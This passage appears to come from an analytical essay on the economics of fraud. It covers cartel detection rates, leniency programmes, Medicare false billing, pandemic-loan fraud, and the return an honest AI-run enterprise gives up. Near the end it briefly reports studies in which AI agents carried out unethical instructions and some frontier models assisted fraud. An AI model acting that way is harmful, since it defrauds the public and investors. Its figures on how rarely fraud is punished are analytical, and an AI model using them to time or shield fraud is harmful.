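The most serious problem, already described, is that h also counts cartels that collapsed on their own. Harrington and Wei estimate the yearly chance of collapse at 8.8% and of discovery at 9.2%, which would mean that authorities find about half of all cartels. But the even split comes from their starting assumptions, which gave both chances the same range, not from the data.

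Cartels that are easy to find are also over-represented among those that were found. If each year half of all cartels had a 20% chance of discovery, the other half had a 2% chance, and every cartel had a 10% chance of collapsing, the average annual chance of discovery would be 11% across all cartels but 16.5% among those that authorities eventually find. For both reasons, the published rates are upper bounds for cartels in general.

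Late start dates also push the estimates up. A cartel's official start is often the earliest date with evidence, or one the firms negotiated with the authorities. If a cartel ran for eight years but the evidence covers only six, its apparent yearly chance of ending is 17% instead of 12.5%.

### Counting firms as ecologists count fish

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, studied firms that the European Commission caught in cartels more than once, using a version of the method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. Ecologists catch some animals, mark them and count how many turn up in the next catch. If they mark 100 fish in a lake and 10 of the next 50 they catch are marked, then about a fifth of all the fish are probably marked, so the lake holds about 500.

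The data cover 110 cases and 492 firms, 94 of which were repeat offenders. Each firm has a record of the years in which the Commission caught it. Let p be the chance of catching a firm in a given year, s₁ the chance that the firm can still be caught again in the year right after a capture, and s₂ the same chance in other years. The probability that a firm caught in year one escapes in year two, gets caught in year three and escapes in year four is

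s₁(1 − p) × s₂p × [(1 − s₁) + s₁(1 − p)]

The bracket is the probability that the firm escaped in year four, either because it had left the group that can be caught or because it was still there and the Commission missed it. Ormosi estimated s₁ at 0.29 and s₂ at 0.88, so with a p of 15% this record would occur about 3% of the time. The method's estimates are the values that make all the firms' actual records as probable as possible.

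The resulting detection rate was below 20% in all but three years between 1985 and 2005, and often below 10%. Unlike the life-span studies, this method lets the rate vary by year. The rate peaked in 1993 and 1998, around the time the United States and the European Union introduced new rewards for confessing. The published version, Ormosi (2014), extended the data to 588 firms and gave similar results. The abstract of the 2011 paper states that less than a fifth of all cartels are discovered, which repeats the confusion between the annual rate and the overall chance of discovery.

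Ormosi calls the estimate an upper bound because it leaves out firms that the Commission never catches. However, a firm counts as catchable even in years when it has stopped colluding, if it later starts again. If repeat offenders collude only half the time, the risk of being caught in a year of collusion is about twice the estimate. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, used records from times when cartels were legal to estimate how much harm cartels would do without enforcement. On their conservative assumptions, the law deters half of that harm, seven times as much as authorities detect. Detected harm is therefore a fourteenth of the harm cartels would do without enforcement, and a seventh of the harm they still do. Earlier work by Davies and Ormosi found that undetected harm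 was at least twice detected harm, so authorities detect at most a third. Both results depend on illegal cartels behaving much like legal ones, but both detected shares are lower than the life-span studies imply if read literally.

### Does a seven-year cartel pay?

At an annual detection rate of 15%, the chance that a cartel is exposed within seven years is 1 − 0.85⁷, or 68%. Suppose its members sell $120 million of goods a year that would have cost $100 million under competition. For simplicity, assume that the cartel runs for the full seven years, loses no customers and pays penalties on the whole period if exposed. Its members then collect $140 million in overcharges on sales of $840 million.

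Cartel members break even if the penalty is

$140 million ÷ 0.68 = $206 million

That is about 1.5 times the overcharge, or 25% of the affected sales. Actual penalties are hard to determine. Boyer and Kotchoni report that American fines are generally 15% to 80% of affected sales, and that the sentencing guidelines start from 20%. Cartel Damage Claims' *Connor and Lande data* (2023) reports that the harm from higher prices can be five times the fine, but this may be too high, because the company earns its money from customers' claims against cartels. Customers can also sue for compensation, so the table adds full compensation of $140 million to some of the fines. It also repeats the calculation for a detection rate of 5%, which gives a 30% chance of exposure within seven years.

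| Penalty if exposed | Total | Expected profit at 15% a year | Expected profit at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of a fifth of the overcharge | $28m | $121m | $132m |
| Fine of 15% of sales | $126m | $54m | $102m |
| Fine of a fifth of the overcharge, plus compensation | $168m | $26m | $89m |
| Fine of 15% of sales, plus compensation | $266m | −$41m | $60m |
| Fine of 20% of sales, plus compensation | $308m | −$69m | $47m |

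At an annual detection rate of 15%, whether the cartel is profitable depends on the penalty. At 5%, it is profitable in every row, and the break-even penalty rises to $464 million, or 55% of affected sales. American law allows victims to claim three times their loss, but at a 5% detection rate, even paying the full $420 million would leave the cartel a small profit. The American Antitrust Institute (2014) thought that authorities catch and convict no more than 25% of cartels, or about 4% a year over seven years. The 5% results in the last column are therefore at least as plausible as those at 15%.

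Assuming that a cartel always lasts seven years understates the break-even penalty. If detection ends the cartel, one caught in its second year is penalized for only two years of overcharges. At a 15% annual detection rate, the break-even penalty is then about twice the overcharge collected before detection, instead of 1.5 times.

Economists disagree about whether actual fines are high enough. Monnier and Combe (2011), in *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, examined 64 European Commission decisions and judged the fines moderate compared with the illicit gains, whatever the chance of detection. Boyer and two co-authors studied the same 64 cartels and concluded that the average fine was higher than deterrence required. They reasoned that cartel members keep deciding whether to continue, so a fine only has to outweigh the profit from continuing a while longer. In the example, the required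 fine is one year's profit divided by the annual detection rate, or $133 million.

*Probability of cartel detection an application to the Peruvian case* (2026) also uses the profit and the probability of detection to calculate a deterrent fine. Both have to cover the same period, because dividing seven years' profit by a one-year probability would give $933 million, which would make almost any real fine look lenient.

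In a cartel, shareholders receive the overcharge, while the managers who arranged it may go to prison. American antitrust prosecutions in fiscal 2010 to 2014 led to more than 295 years of prison sentences and $5.14 billion in fines. In accounting fraud, by contrast, executives often profit at the shareholders' expense.

### Paying the first firm to confess

Leniency programmes let the first cartel member to confess escape the fine. The US programme received only about one application a year until 1993, according to Competition Policy International, because prosecutors could refuse immunity at their discretion. The Department of Justice then made immunity practically automatic for the first applicant, and the European Commission introduced its own programme in 1996. By 2008, about two-thirds of the Commission's recent cartel charges rested on leniency applications (*Triggering Inspections*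 (2008)).

The programmes work by making each member afraid that another will confess first. Let V be what a firm expects to earn if the cartel survives, F the fine, D the compensation it would owe customers and r the chance that another member confesses. Staying silent is worth (1 − r)V − r(F + D), and confessing costs D. The firm should confess if

r > (V + D) ÷ (V + F + D)

With V at $20 million, F at $80 million and no compensation to pay, a firm should confess once it thinks the chance of someone else confessing exceeds 20%. If it would also owe customers $40 million, the threshold rises to 43%. Private lawsuits therefore make price fixing more expensive, but they also discourage firms from confessing.

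If the cartel has already collapsed, V is zero and confessing is much more tempting. This may explain why leniency appears to produce more cases without ending many healthy cartels. Ormosi describes a study by Nathan Miller that found more detection but no extra deterrence after the American reform of 1993. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow analysed over 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that the stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up.

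### Whether confessions have fallen

Leniency applications, in which cartel members confess, fell sharply until 2020 and have only partly recovered. The OECD's *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends* gives the yearly change in applications, which we can use to calculate their level relative to 2015. The figures exclude the United States.

| Year | Change on previous year | Level (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
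| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

The fall to 2020 matches earlier OECD figures reported by PYMNTS, which show an average of 12 applications per jurisdiction in 2015 and 4.4 in 2020. The pandemic explains part of it, since authorities could not carry out surprise inspections and firms had less to fear from staying silent. Applications rose to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD (2025)), but fell back below the 2019 level in 2024. Ten more jurisdictions introduced programmes during the decade, so the decline per programme is probably steeper than the decline in the total.

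Fewer confessions could mean that there are fewer cartels, or that their members are less afraid of being caught. Possible causes listed by the OECD include deterrence from earlier cases, growing liability to customers, and authorities neglecting their own detective work because they had come to rely on confessions. The last two would lower the chance of detection. Authorities opened 20% more cartel investigations in 2024 than in 2023, so they may be starting to find more cases by other means, but the number of investigations fell by about a third over the decade.

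Fines are a poor guide to the trend because a few cases dominate them. According to JD Supra's *Global Antitrust Enforcement Report* (2026), antitrust fines in the jurisdictions it covers rose to $7.7 billion in 2025, the highest since 2021, while the number of infringement decisions fell from 341 to 279. Both totals include antitrust offences other than cartels.

If two-thirds of detection depends on confessions, and confessions stay 37% below their 2015 level while the number of cartels is unchanged, an annual detection rate of 15% falls to about 11%. The chance of detecting a seven-year cartel then drops from 68% to 57%, and the break-even penalty in the example rises from $206 million to about $247 million.

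## False billing of public programmes: Medicare and pandemic loans

A company that bills the state for work it did not do, or for a patient who did not qualify, takes money directly from the treasury. The payments are on record, but researchers have to work out which were false. With a cartel, they have to estimate what prices would have been without the fraud.

Most of the evidence comes from American health care. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for disabled people and people over 65, pays hospitals and other providers based on the claims they submit. Patients usually can't judge whether they needed a treatment, and officials rarely see the patient. Leder-Luis and Malani, in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, define fraud as any gap between the care a patient qualifies for, the care provided and the care billed. This definition is broader than the one in securities law because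 it doesn't require intent to deceive.

### How a private person can sue for the government

Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false bill to the US federal government is liable for up to three times the amount. Since Congress strengthened the Act in 1986, thousands of private people with evidence of such fraud, often employees, have hired lawyers and sued in the government's name. The Justice Department can join the case with its own lawyers. The whistleblower receives 15–25% of the recovery if the department joins and 25–30% if it does not. The SEC, by contrast, pays whistleblowers for information that helps it bring its own case.

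*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis 2023) uses the Justice Department's records of 5,967 completed whistleblower suits. Of the 3,269 about health care, only 35.7% recovered any money. The median recovery was $1.5 million, of which the whistleblower received about $250,000, and the median suit took 2.6 years. The Justice Department joined 31.6% of the health-care suits, and 91% of those succeeded, which implies a success rate of about 10% for the rest.

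Suing is worthwhile for a whistleblower and lawyer if

chance of winning × share × recovery > cost of the case

A whistleblower with the average 35.7% chance of winning and a 20% share of a $1.5 million recovery would expect to receive $107,000 (0.357 × 0.2 × $1.5 million). That is less than the $122,000 cost of the median malpractice suit, which Leder-Luis uses as a guide to legal costs. A company that overbills by modest amounts is therefore unlikely to face a suit unless the evidence is unusually strong.

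False Claims Act settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, the highest annual total so far. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of this and whistleblower suits for more than $5.3 billion, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits, up from 980 the year before. The total was about $3.1 billion in 2024, and the previous record was $6.2 billion in 2014, according to Paul Hastings' *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025*.

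Not all of the $6.8 billion has reached the government. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that it includes judgments under appeal, such as $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. Without that judgment, the 2025 total would still be well above 2024's but below 2014's.

The $5.7 billion for health care is only about half a percent of the $1.1 trillion a year that Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, were spending in the late 2010s. The Government Accountability Office estimated that 8% of Medicare's direct payments to providers in 2017 were "improper", meaning that they lacked the documents to show they were correct. This is not a fraud rate, because it includes honest paperwork mistakes and misses frauds with convincing paperwork.

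### What four groups of Medicare suits prevented

A suit can save more than it recovers if other providers stop billing in the same way. Leder-Luis estimated these savings for the four largest groups of suits that could be traced in Medicare's data, comparing Medicare's monthly spending on the disputed billing with a prediction of that spending without the suits. The prediction is usually a weighted mix of other kinds of medical spending that had risen similarly, sometimes a few years earlier or later. The spending deterred is the sum of the monthly gaps over the five years after the first suit, discounted at 10% a year.

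| Disputed billing | Settlements | Spending deterred | Deterred per dollar settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra payments for very expensive patients | $923m | $17.5bn | $18.92 |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600m | −$0.04bn | −$0.07 |
| Overnight stays for a simple spine repair | $214m | $0.28bn | $1.31 |
| Other unnecessary hospital admissions | $172m | $1.2bn | $7.09 |
| All four | $1.9bn | $18.9bn | $9.90 |

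The suits over extra payments account for 92% of the total. Medicare normally pays a hospital a fixed amount for each diagnosis and adds an "outlier" payment for patients whose care costs far more than usual. Hospitals could collect more of these payments by manipulating the costs they reported. The hospital chain Tenet settled such allegations for $788 million in 2006 without admitting guilt.

The $17.5 billion estimate is based on the assumption that outlier payments, already about $500 million a month, would have kept rising at roughly their earlier pace for five more years. Medicare would probably have stepped in before then. It rewrote the payment formula in 2003, within a year of the first suit, so some of the savings probably came from the new formula, although the suit may have prompted the change. The other three groups deterred about $1.5 billion, compared with settlements of about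 $1.0 billion.

Leder-Luis also tried other predictions. Assuming that spending would have stayed at its level before each suit gives $5.6 billion, extending the earlier trend gives $13.7 billion, and adjusting for changes common to all spending in a given month gives $27.6 billion. Even the lowest figure, which is the safest, is about three times the settlements.

The government's own costs were low, at most $108.5 million for all the health-care suits of 2018. Private legal costs probably added a similar amount. Patients went home sooner after the spine-repair suits, and Leder-Luis found no evidence that their health suffered.

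After the suits, outlier payments fell by more than half, or at least $250 million a month. If all of that had been false billing, the $923 million in settlements would cover less than four months of it. Manipulating their costs was therefore probably profitable for the hospitals as a group, even after the penalties.

### Ambulances as taxis

*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) examines false billing by much smaller companies. People with kidney failure usually need dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood, three times a week. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient cannot travel safely any other way. Between 2003 and 2017 it spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million non-emergency rides for dialysis patients, many of whom could have taken a car or a bus.

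The average ride cost Medicare $205, and patients who used the service took about 20 rides a month. One regular passenger therefore brought in about $48,000 a year, and ten would have brought a company almost half a million dollars. Some companies paid patients to ride or to recruit others. The number of rides more than tripled between 2003 and 2014, while the number of patients with kidney failure grew by 54%.

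The government tried three remedies. Prosecutors brought 43 criminal cases, and there were 26 civil suits under the False Claims Act. Medicare also began to require companies to document a patient's medical need and get approval before it would pay for regular rides. This rule took effect in three states in December 2014 and in five more and Washington, DC, in 2016. For each remedy, Eliason and colleagues compared changes in places that had experienced it with changes in places that had not yet done so.

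Requiring approval in advance cut payments by 68%, and the drop was immediate and lasting. Payments fell by 19% in the two years after the first criminal case in a district, although this estimate is only borderline statistically significant. Civil suits had no detectable effect.

The approval rule also makes it possible to estimate how much billing was improper without relying on anyone being caught, which is rare in research on fraud. If every company that lost business had been giving unnecessary rides, about two-thirds of the spending was improper. Some patients who qualified may have lost their rides because of the paperwork. But patients attended almost exactly as many dialysis sessions as before, hospital stays and deaths did not rise, and those who kept their rides were sicker on average.

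The fall was almost as large in the places that joined in 2016 (66%) as in the first three states (70%), where unusually common ambulance claims could have exaggerated the result. Eliason and colleagues estimate that applying the same rule from 2003 would have saved $4.8 billion of the $7.7 billion.

### Why lawsuits did so little

The fraud was worth the risk because the chance of a case was small and a company that lost one often had little left to pay with. Eliason and colleagues estimate that about 1,150 firms may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014. Of these, 28 (2.4%) faced criminal cases and 44 (3.8%) faced civil suits. The combined chance of about 6% is close to the 6.4% estimated for companies that bribe foreign officials.

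In the 27 cases with data, the government recovered an average of just under $1.2 million, or 51% of what the defendants owed. Defendants had paid in full in ten cases and less than a fifth in 11. The firms that faced cases had received an average of $5.4 million each from Medicare. The table shows how much the chance of a case and the ability to pay matter, using both the amounts recovered and the full triple penalty.

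| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost at a 6% chance | Expected cost if a case were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government actually recovered | $1.2m | $72,000 | $1.2m |
| Three times the firm's receipts, paid in full | $16.2m | $1.0m | $16.2m |

The expected cost of $72,000 is 1.3% of receipts, so the fraud was profitable for almost any company that covered its running costs. Suing every company would not have been enough on its own to change that, because each would have kept most of the money. Making every defendant pay in full would not have been enough on its own either, because the expected penalty would still have been less than a fifth of receipts. Eliason and colleagues call such companies "fly-by-night" because the owner can spend the money and close the company before a court reaches a judgment.

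Requiring approval in advance avoids both problems by stopping the payment. Medicare rejected 65% of requests in the first year. Eliason and colleagues estimate that the rule cut a fraudulent firm's revenue by about 70%, or $3.8 million. Medicare's chief actuary estimated that running it nationwide would cost under $30 million a year after the first year, which is about what 100 lawsuits cost.

The two Medicare studies cover different kinds of company, which may explain why they seem to disagree about lawsuits. A hospital chain has buildings, lenders and other Medicare business to protect, and Medicare can exclude it if it breaks the terms of a settlement, whereas an ambulance company can close down. The ambulance study also can't measure how much fraud the law prevents just by existing, because prosecutors could have brought cases in every district throughout the period.

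Reputational loss, the largest cost to companies caught with false accounts, hardly restrained the ambulance companies. Medicare pays any enrolled company at set rates and does not shop around, and patients had little reason to leave because they got convenient rides and sometimes cash. Medicare's payments to companies did not fall noticeably after civil suits, but criminal charges cut them to nearly zero, because owners could go to prison and most of the companies closed.

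### The pandemic loans

Speed mattered even more in the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government provided $793 billion in forgivable loans to small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Private lenders processed the applications for a fee, and the government bore the losses. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared the public loan records with other databases and looked for four markers of a false application:

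- The borrower claimed to be a registered company but did not appear in state registers.
- Several businesses at one home address received loans.
- The loan implied far higher pay per worker than was normal for the industry and area.
- The borrower reported a very different number of jobs to another relief programme.

Conflicting employee counts can indicate fraud because the two pandemic programmes gave applicants reasons to report different numbers. The grant programme paid $1,000 per employee, up to $10,000, so applicants gained by claiming ten workers. The loan programme let a one-person business borrow up to $20,833. Many borrowers reported ten employees to the grant programme and only themselves to the loan programme.

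*Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (2022), which summarises the research for a congressional committee, reports that 1.41 million pandemic loans worth $64.2 billion had at least one marker of possible fraud. These were about 12% of the loans and 8% of the money. A broader test raises the total to $117.3 billion by lowering the threshold for suspicious pay and adding loans in places where borrowers outnumbered the businesses in the census.

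Suspicious loans were most common at fintechs, lenders that work mainly online. McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* puts their rate of suspicious loans at 23%, and the 12 lenders with the highest rates were all fintechs. An August 2021 draft by Griffin and colleagues reports that the three largest, Cross River, Capital Plus and Harvest, each earned over $900 million in processing fees while their rates of suspicious lending rose. Across the programme, lenders earned $36.2 billion in fees (Banking Dive).

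None of this shows that a lender knew its borrowers were lying. But a lender that checked carefully would have lost fees without saving any money, since the government was covering the losses. Square and Intuit, two fintechs with established customers and reputations, had some of the lowest rates. Blueacorn, which arranged loans for Capital Plus, did not exist before April 2020 and was set up for this programme (Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure?*). A company like that has no existing customers to lose and may not need repeat business.

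### Why a marker does not prove fraud

The strongest criticism of the loan study comes from a paper that Blueacorn funded, *Using Metrics of Potential Misreporting to Assess the Extent of PPP Fraud* (Dominitz, 2022). Dominitz argues that the study's markers are more likely to flag genuine loans when the business is very small. Two freelancers who share a house can both be genuine, and a small business is easier to miss when matching names across databases. Of the borrowers from Blueacorn's lenders, 99.8% reported a single job and over 90% gave a home address.

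The rules also changed in March 2021 to let sole traders base their loans on gross income instead of profit. A hairdresser with $100,000 of sales and $60,000 of costs could then borrow as if earning $100,000, which looks suspicious next to local wages but is legal. The change may explain part of the increase that Griffin and colleagues found in 2021, when suspicious lending by fintechs was four times its level at the start of the programme.

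Dominitz also points out that the total changed between drafts of the study, from 1.8 million loans to 2.1 million and then 1.5 million. More importantly, nobody knows what share of flagged loans were false or how many false loans the markers missed. The formula for false alarms in prediction models applies here too. Suppose the markers catch 60% of false loans. If they also flag 5% of honest ones, a flagged share of 12% means about 13% of all loans were false. If they instead flag 10% of honest ones, the same flagged share means 4% of all loans were false.

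Blueacorn has an obvious interest in the result, but Griffin also runs a firm that investigates financial fraud for clients. Griffin accepts that each marker "is not proof of fraud on its own" and says the estimates leave out many kinds of abuse, such as spending loan money on forbidden purposes.

Several patterns are hard to explain without widespread fraud. Flagged loans were much more common at the largest amount a borrower could claim per worker. Fintech borrowers were 3.4 times as likely as others to have a felony record. In downtown Chicago, 938 borrowers each received exactly $20,000 for "miscellaneous crop farming". It is reasonable to conclude that hundreds of thousands of loans were false, but not that all 1.41 million flagged loans were.

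The fraud also seems to have spread from person to person. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024) found in *Is Fraud Contagious?* that suspicious lending grew faster in areas whose residents had many Facebook friends in places where it was already common, even when those places were far away. Members of online groups that traded tips on "methods" had more suspicious loans than members of ordinary groups about the same programmes. How common a fraud is may therefore depend partly on how many people have seen it work.

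Lax private lenders cannot be the whole explanation either. The Small Business Administration, which ran both programmes, made its pandemic disaster loans directly. Its inspector general classed $136 billion of them, a third of the total, as potentially fraudulent, though this label should be treated with the same caution as the markers.

### Prosecutions and recoveries so far

By August 2021, the Justice Department had announced 162 criminal complaints about 355 pandemic loans. In July 2022, Griffin told Congress that prosecutors had pursued fewer than one in 10,000 of the loans the study had flagged, while the government had forgiven over 90% of them. If only a quarter of the flagged loans were false, and all the prosecutions concerned those, the chance of prosecution for a false loan would still have been below one in 2,500 at that point.

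The number of cases has certainly grown since then, but no more recent rate is available. According to the American Bankers Association's *PPP Background*, prosecutors have ten years to bring a case, so they can still charge borrowers into 2031. They also have plenty of leads, since the agency's fraud hotline had received more than 54,000 complaints about the programme by December 2021.

Recoveries are also small. The Justice Department says its work in 2025 recovered "hundreds of millions of dollars" lost to pandemic fraud. Even $900 million would be 1.4% of the $64.2 billion in flagged loans.

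A borrower who falsely claimed the maximum for a one-person business gained $20,833. If the chance of prosecution is one in 10,000, the penalty would have to be worth $208 million to offset that gain. Even if prosecutors eventually pursue a hundred times as many loans, the penalty would have to be worth about $2 million, far more than most people with a one-person business could pay. As with the ambulance companies, only the threat of prison is likely to outweigh the money.

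## What an honest AI-run enterprise would forgo

Ambulance companies that billed Medicare for needless rides usually kept most of the money, while shareholders of companies that falsified their accounts usually lost more than they had gained from the fraud. An enterprise run by an honest AI would commit neither kind of fraud, but it would give up money only by refusing to bill for needless rides.

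### The cases side by side

The table collects the main figures for each offence. "Expected return" is the ex ante value of the act.

| | False accounts | Foreign bribery | Price fixing | Needless ambulance rides | Pandemic loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | About 10% of large US companies in an average year | 23% of companies with foreign sales, at least once in 36 years | Unknown | About 1,150 firms, 2007–2014 | Perhaps 4–13% of loans |
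| Chance of exposure or punishment | One in three exposed; 3.5–26% punished | 6.4% punished | At most 13–17% a year, perhaps 5% | 6% sued or prosecuted | Below 1 in 2,500 prosecuted by mid-2022 |
| Gain | $1 per $1 of inflated value, for owners who sell | 2.67% of market capitalization after the bribe | About 20% on the price | About $3.8m of revenue per firm | Up to $20,833 for a one-person business |
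| Penalty if caught | $3.08 per $1 of inflated value, plus the correction | 5.1% of market capitalization | Fines often 15–80% of affected sales, plus compensation | $1.2m recovered on average | Repayment, sometimes prison |
| Expected return | −$0.11 to −$0.80 per $1 for owners who keep their shares | +2.35% of market capitalization | +6% to +16% of sales at 5% a year; −8% to +14% at 15% | Positive | Positive |
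| Who receives it | People who sell shares, often executives | Shareholders | Shareholders of every member | The company's owner | The borrower, and the lender through fees |
| Reliability | Fair for exposure, poor for undiscovered losses | Fair for penalties, poor for prevalence | Fair for overcharges, poor for detection | Good, because the approval rule gives a separate check | Poor for the number of false loans |

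Whether fraud pays the company depends mostly on who loses the money and whether they can retaliate. False accounts deceive investors and lenders, whose goodwill the company will need again. Bribery and false billing mostly harm public bodies and competitors, which don't usually supply the company with capital.

Refusing to fix prices puts an honest enterprise at less of a disadvantage to its rivals than the large gains from price fixing suggest. In the earlier cartel example, the members charge $120 for a product that costs $90 to make and would sell for $100 under competition. An honest producer that stays outside can charge $119, earn $29 a unit and take some of the cartel's customers. If its refusal prevents the cartel from forming, every producer earns $10 a unit, so its rivals lose the cartel's profits too. Bribery and false billing are different because one company can profit from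 them while its competitors stay honest.

### Where strategy stealing stops

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered a world in which some AI systems pursue goals that people do not share. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning resources, such as money, that are useful for almost any later purpose. The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a guaranteed win in these games, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

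If people can copy any strategy a ruthless AI system uses, those who start with most of the world's resources and have AI systems working for them should keep most of those resources. They can invest in the same industries as the ruthless system, build the same factories and hire the same talent. They could also pay the same bribes, but fraud is an exception because a group that wants an honest enterprise would give up part of what it is competing for by committing it. If the group stays honest, it earns less than the ruthless system by the amount that fraud would have returned.

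In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai raised a different kind of exception. An AI system that defers to its user may have to respect the user's mistakes, and a rival system could exploit them. Dai thought strategy stealing was better treated as a goal to work towards than as a default assumption. Christiano replied that he meant it as something to assume for the sake of argument. Refusing fraud is an easier exception to analyse than deferring to a confused user, because the people in charge understand the strategy they are rejecting and can estimate what they lose by rejecting it.

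Christiano and Dai also discussed whether an advantage for unaligned systems would be a one-time gain or would change the competition itself. Christiano thought that caring more about the distant future might give such systems a one-time advantage. Dai answered that even this could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. The same distinction matters for fraud, because a loss of half a percent hardly affects an enterprise if it happens once but compounds if it recurs every year.

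The honest group may also include voters, regulators and customers, who can remove the opportunity for fraud instead of copying it. When Medicare began requiring approval before it paid for regular ambulance rides, payments fell by 68%, and honest ambulance companies presumably then gave up less by not committing fraud.

### Three estimates from the bribery figures

Bribery is the best case for estimating the forgone return, because Karpoff and colleagues measured the gain and the penalty in the same unit. If a rival gains an extra share g of its value each year and reinvests it, the honest firm's size relative to the rival after T years is

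1 ÷ (1 + g)^T

About 22.9% of companies with foreign sales bribed at least once, and the expected profit from bribing was 2.35% of market capitalization. Multiplying the two shows that an honest firm gave up, on average, about 0.54% of its value once in 36 years. This assumes that every company the prediction model flagged really bribed, that each did so once, and that no firm could have won its contract honestly. With the other cut-offs Karpoff and colleagues tried, the result ranges from 0.07% to 1.4%.

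A rival that wins one bribed project every five years gains 2.35% ÷ 5, or 0.47% a year. After 20 years, an honest firm that started at the same size would be 91% as large as the rival. This assumes that the rival wins every time it bribes, that the honest firm always loses the same contracts, and that the contracts grow in step with the rival. The last assumption is doubtful because the average profit in dollars was only about 0.09% of the average company's value.

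**A firm that cheats wherever it pays.** If the rival wins a bribed project every year, it gains 2.35% a year, and the honest firm ends up at 63% of the rival's size. The rival could also join cartels covering a fifth of its sales, in markets where the honest firm does not compete. If the rival is worth 1.5 times its annual sales, the cartels would add about 0.75% of its value a year, based on the lowest expected return for a 5% detection rate. The honest firm would then end up at 54% of the rival's size.

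| Rival's conduct | Rival's yearly gain | Honest firm's size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One average chance of bribery in 36 years | 0.54%, once | 99.5% |
| One bribed project every five years | 0.47% | 91% |
| Same, but a bribe wins 60% of bids and an honest offer 30% | 0.09% | 98% |
| Same as the second row, with the dollar figures for large companies | 0.02% | 99.6% |
| One bribed project every year | 2.35% | 63% |
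| One every year, plus cartels on a fifth of sales | 3.1% | 54% |

The last two rows are close to the worst case for an ordinary company. If each bribe carries a 6.4% chance of punishment, a firm that bribed every year would have a 73% chance of being punished at least once in 20 years. The 2.35% already includes the average penalty, but prosecutors would probably treat a repeat offender more harshly than average. Few companies can find a corrupt contract worth more than 3% of their value every year, and competitors who also bribe would push up the price officials charge.

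The forgone return can be much larger in a market that exists mainly because of fraud. An ambulance company that stopped providing needless rides would have lost about 70% of its revenue. But Medicare spent only about $500 million a year on non-emergency rides for dialysis patients, so an enterprise seeking large-scale influence could not have grown very far there.

The 20-year horizon could be shorter for an AI-run enterprise, which might bid for contracts and reinvest the proceeds much faster than human managers do. If it completed 20 years' worth of projects in five, the honest firm would reach the same relative size in five years. The human data don't show whether corrupt contracts would become available that much faster, since officials, budgets and public tenders would still set the pace.

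### The losses that honest owners avoid

Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud costs shareholders 1.6% of the stock market's value each year. This is a cost of committing fraud, not of competing honestly, because the estimate counts only losses to the owners of companies that commit fraud. Suppose a market has ten companies worth $100 each, and one of them loses $15.60 through fraud. The market loses 1.6% of its value, but the nine honest companies are still worth $100 each, and each one's share of the market rises from 10% to 10.16%.

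In the lowest corrected version of the estimate, the loss from falsifying accounts is about 0.4% a year, close to the 0.47% a year that a firm gains by bribing every five years. A rival that did both, falsifying its accounts as often as the average large company, would therefore do about as well as the honest firm. But a careful rival would bribe and keep its accounts otherwise accurate, so honest firms cannot count on the savings from accurate accounts to offset the gains they forgo by not bribing.

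Fraud can also hurt the owners of honest companies. Investors who can't tell honest accounts from false ones may pay less for every company's shares, and an honest company may have to spend money proving that its figures are right.

### Whether human figures carry over

All the rates in the table come from companies run by people. Replacing staff with AI agents would change who knows about a fraud, what evidence it leaves and whom the law can punish.

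An AI-run company would have fewer people who could report fraud. Employees exposed about 26 of the 216 large frauds that Dyck and colleagues traced. Had those frauds gone unexposed, the chance of exposure would fall from 33% to about 29%, or to 26% if the media's scoops also depended on insiders. The chance would fall more for false billing, because employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds, and whistleblower suits brought in more than three-quarters of the record False Claims Act total for 2025. It would fall least for bribery, since whistleblowers exposed only 7% of the worldwide cases and the official who takes the bribe would still be human. These figures come from companies with human employees, so applying them to a company with none is an inference.

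Staff also limit fraud by refusing to take part. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that machine agents were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A dishonest owner would therefore have less trouble finding willing staff if the staff were AI.

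AI agents may sometimes report misconduct themselves. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes case studies in which some frontier models assisted fraud and others coached whistleblowers. A company could not be sure which behavior it would get, though it could presumably test a model before trusting it with a secret.

**Better records.** Prosecutors find intent hard to prove because people rarely write it down, but AI agents often record theirs. Eugene Soltes, who also studied companies' internal misconduct records, told the Harvard Gazette that agents' reasoning logs can sometimes resemble *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law requires (*Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, 2026). Complete logs could make punishment much more likely once an investigation has begun.

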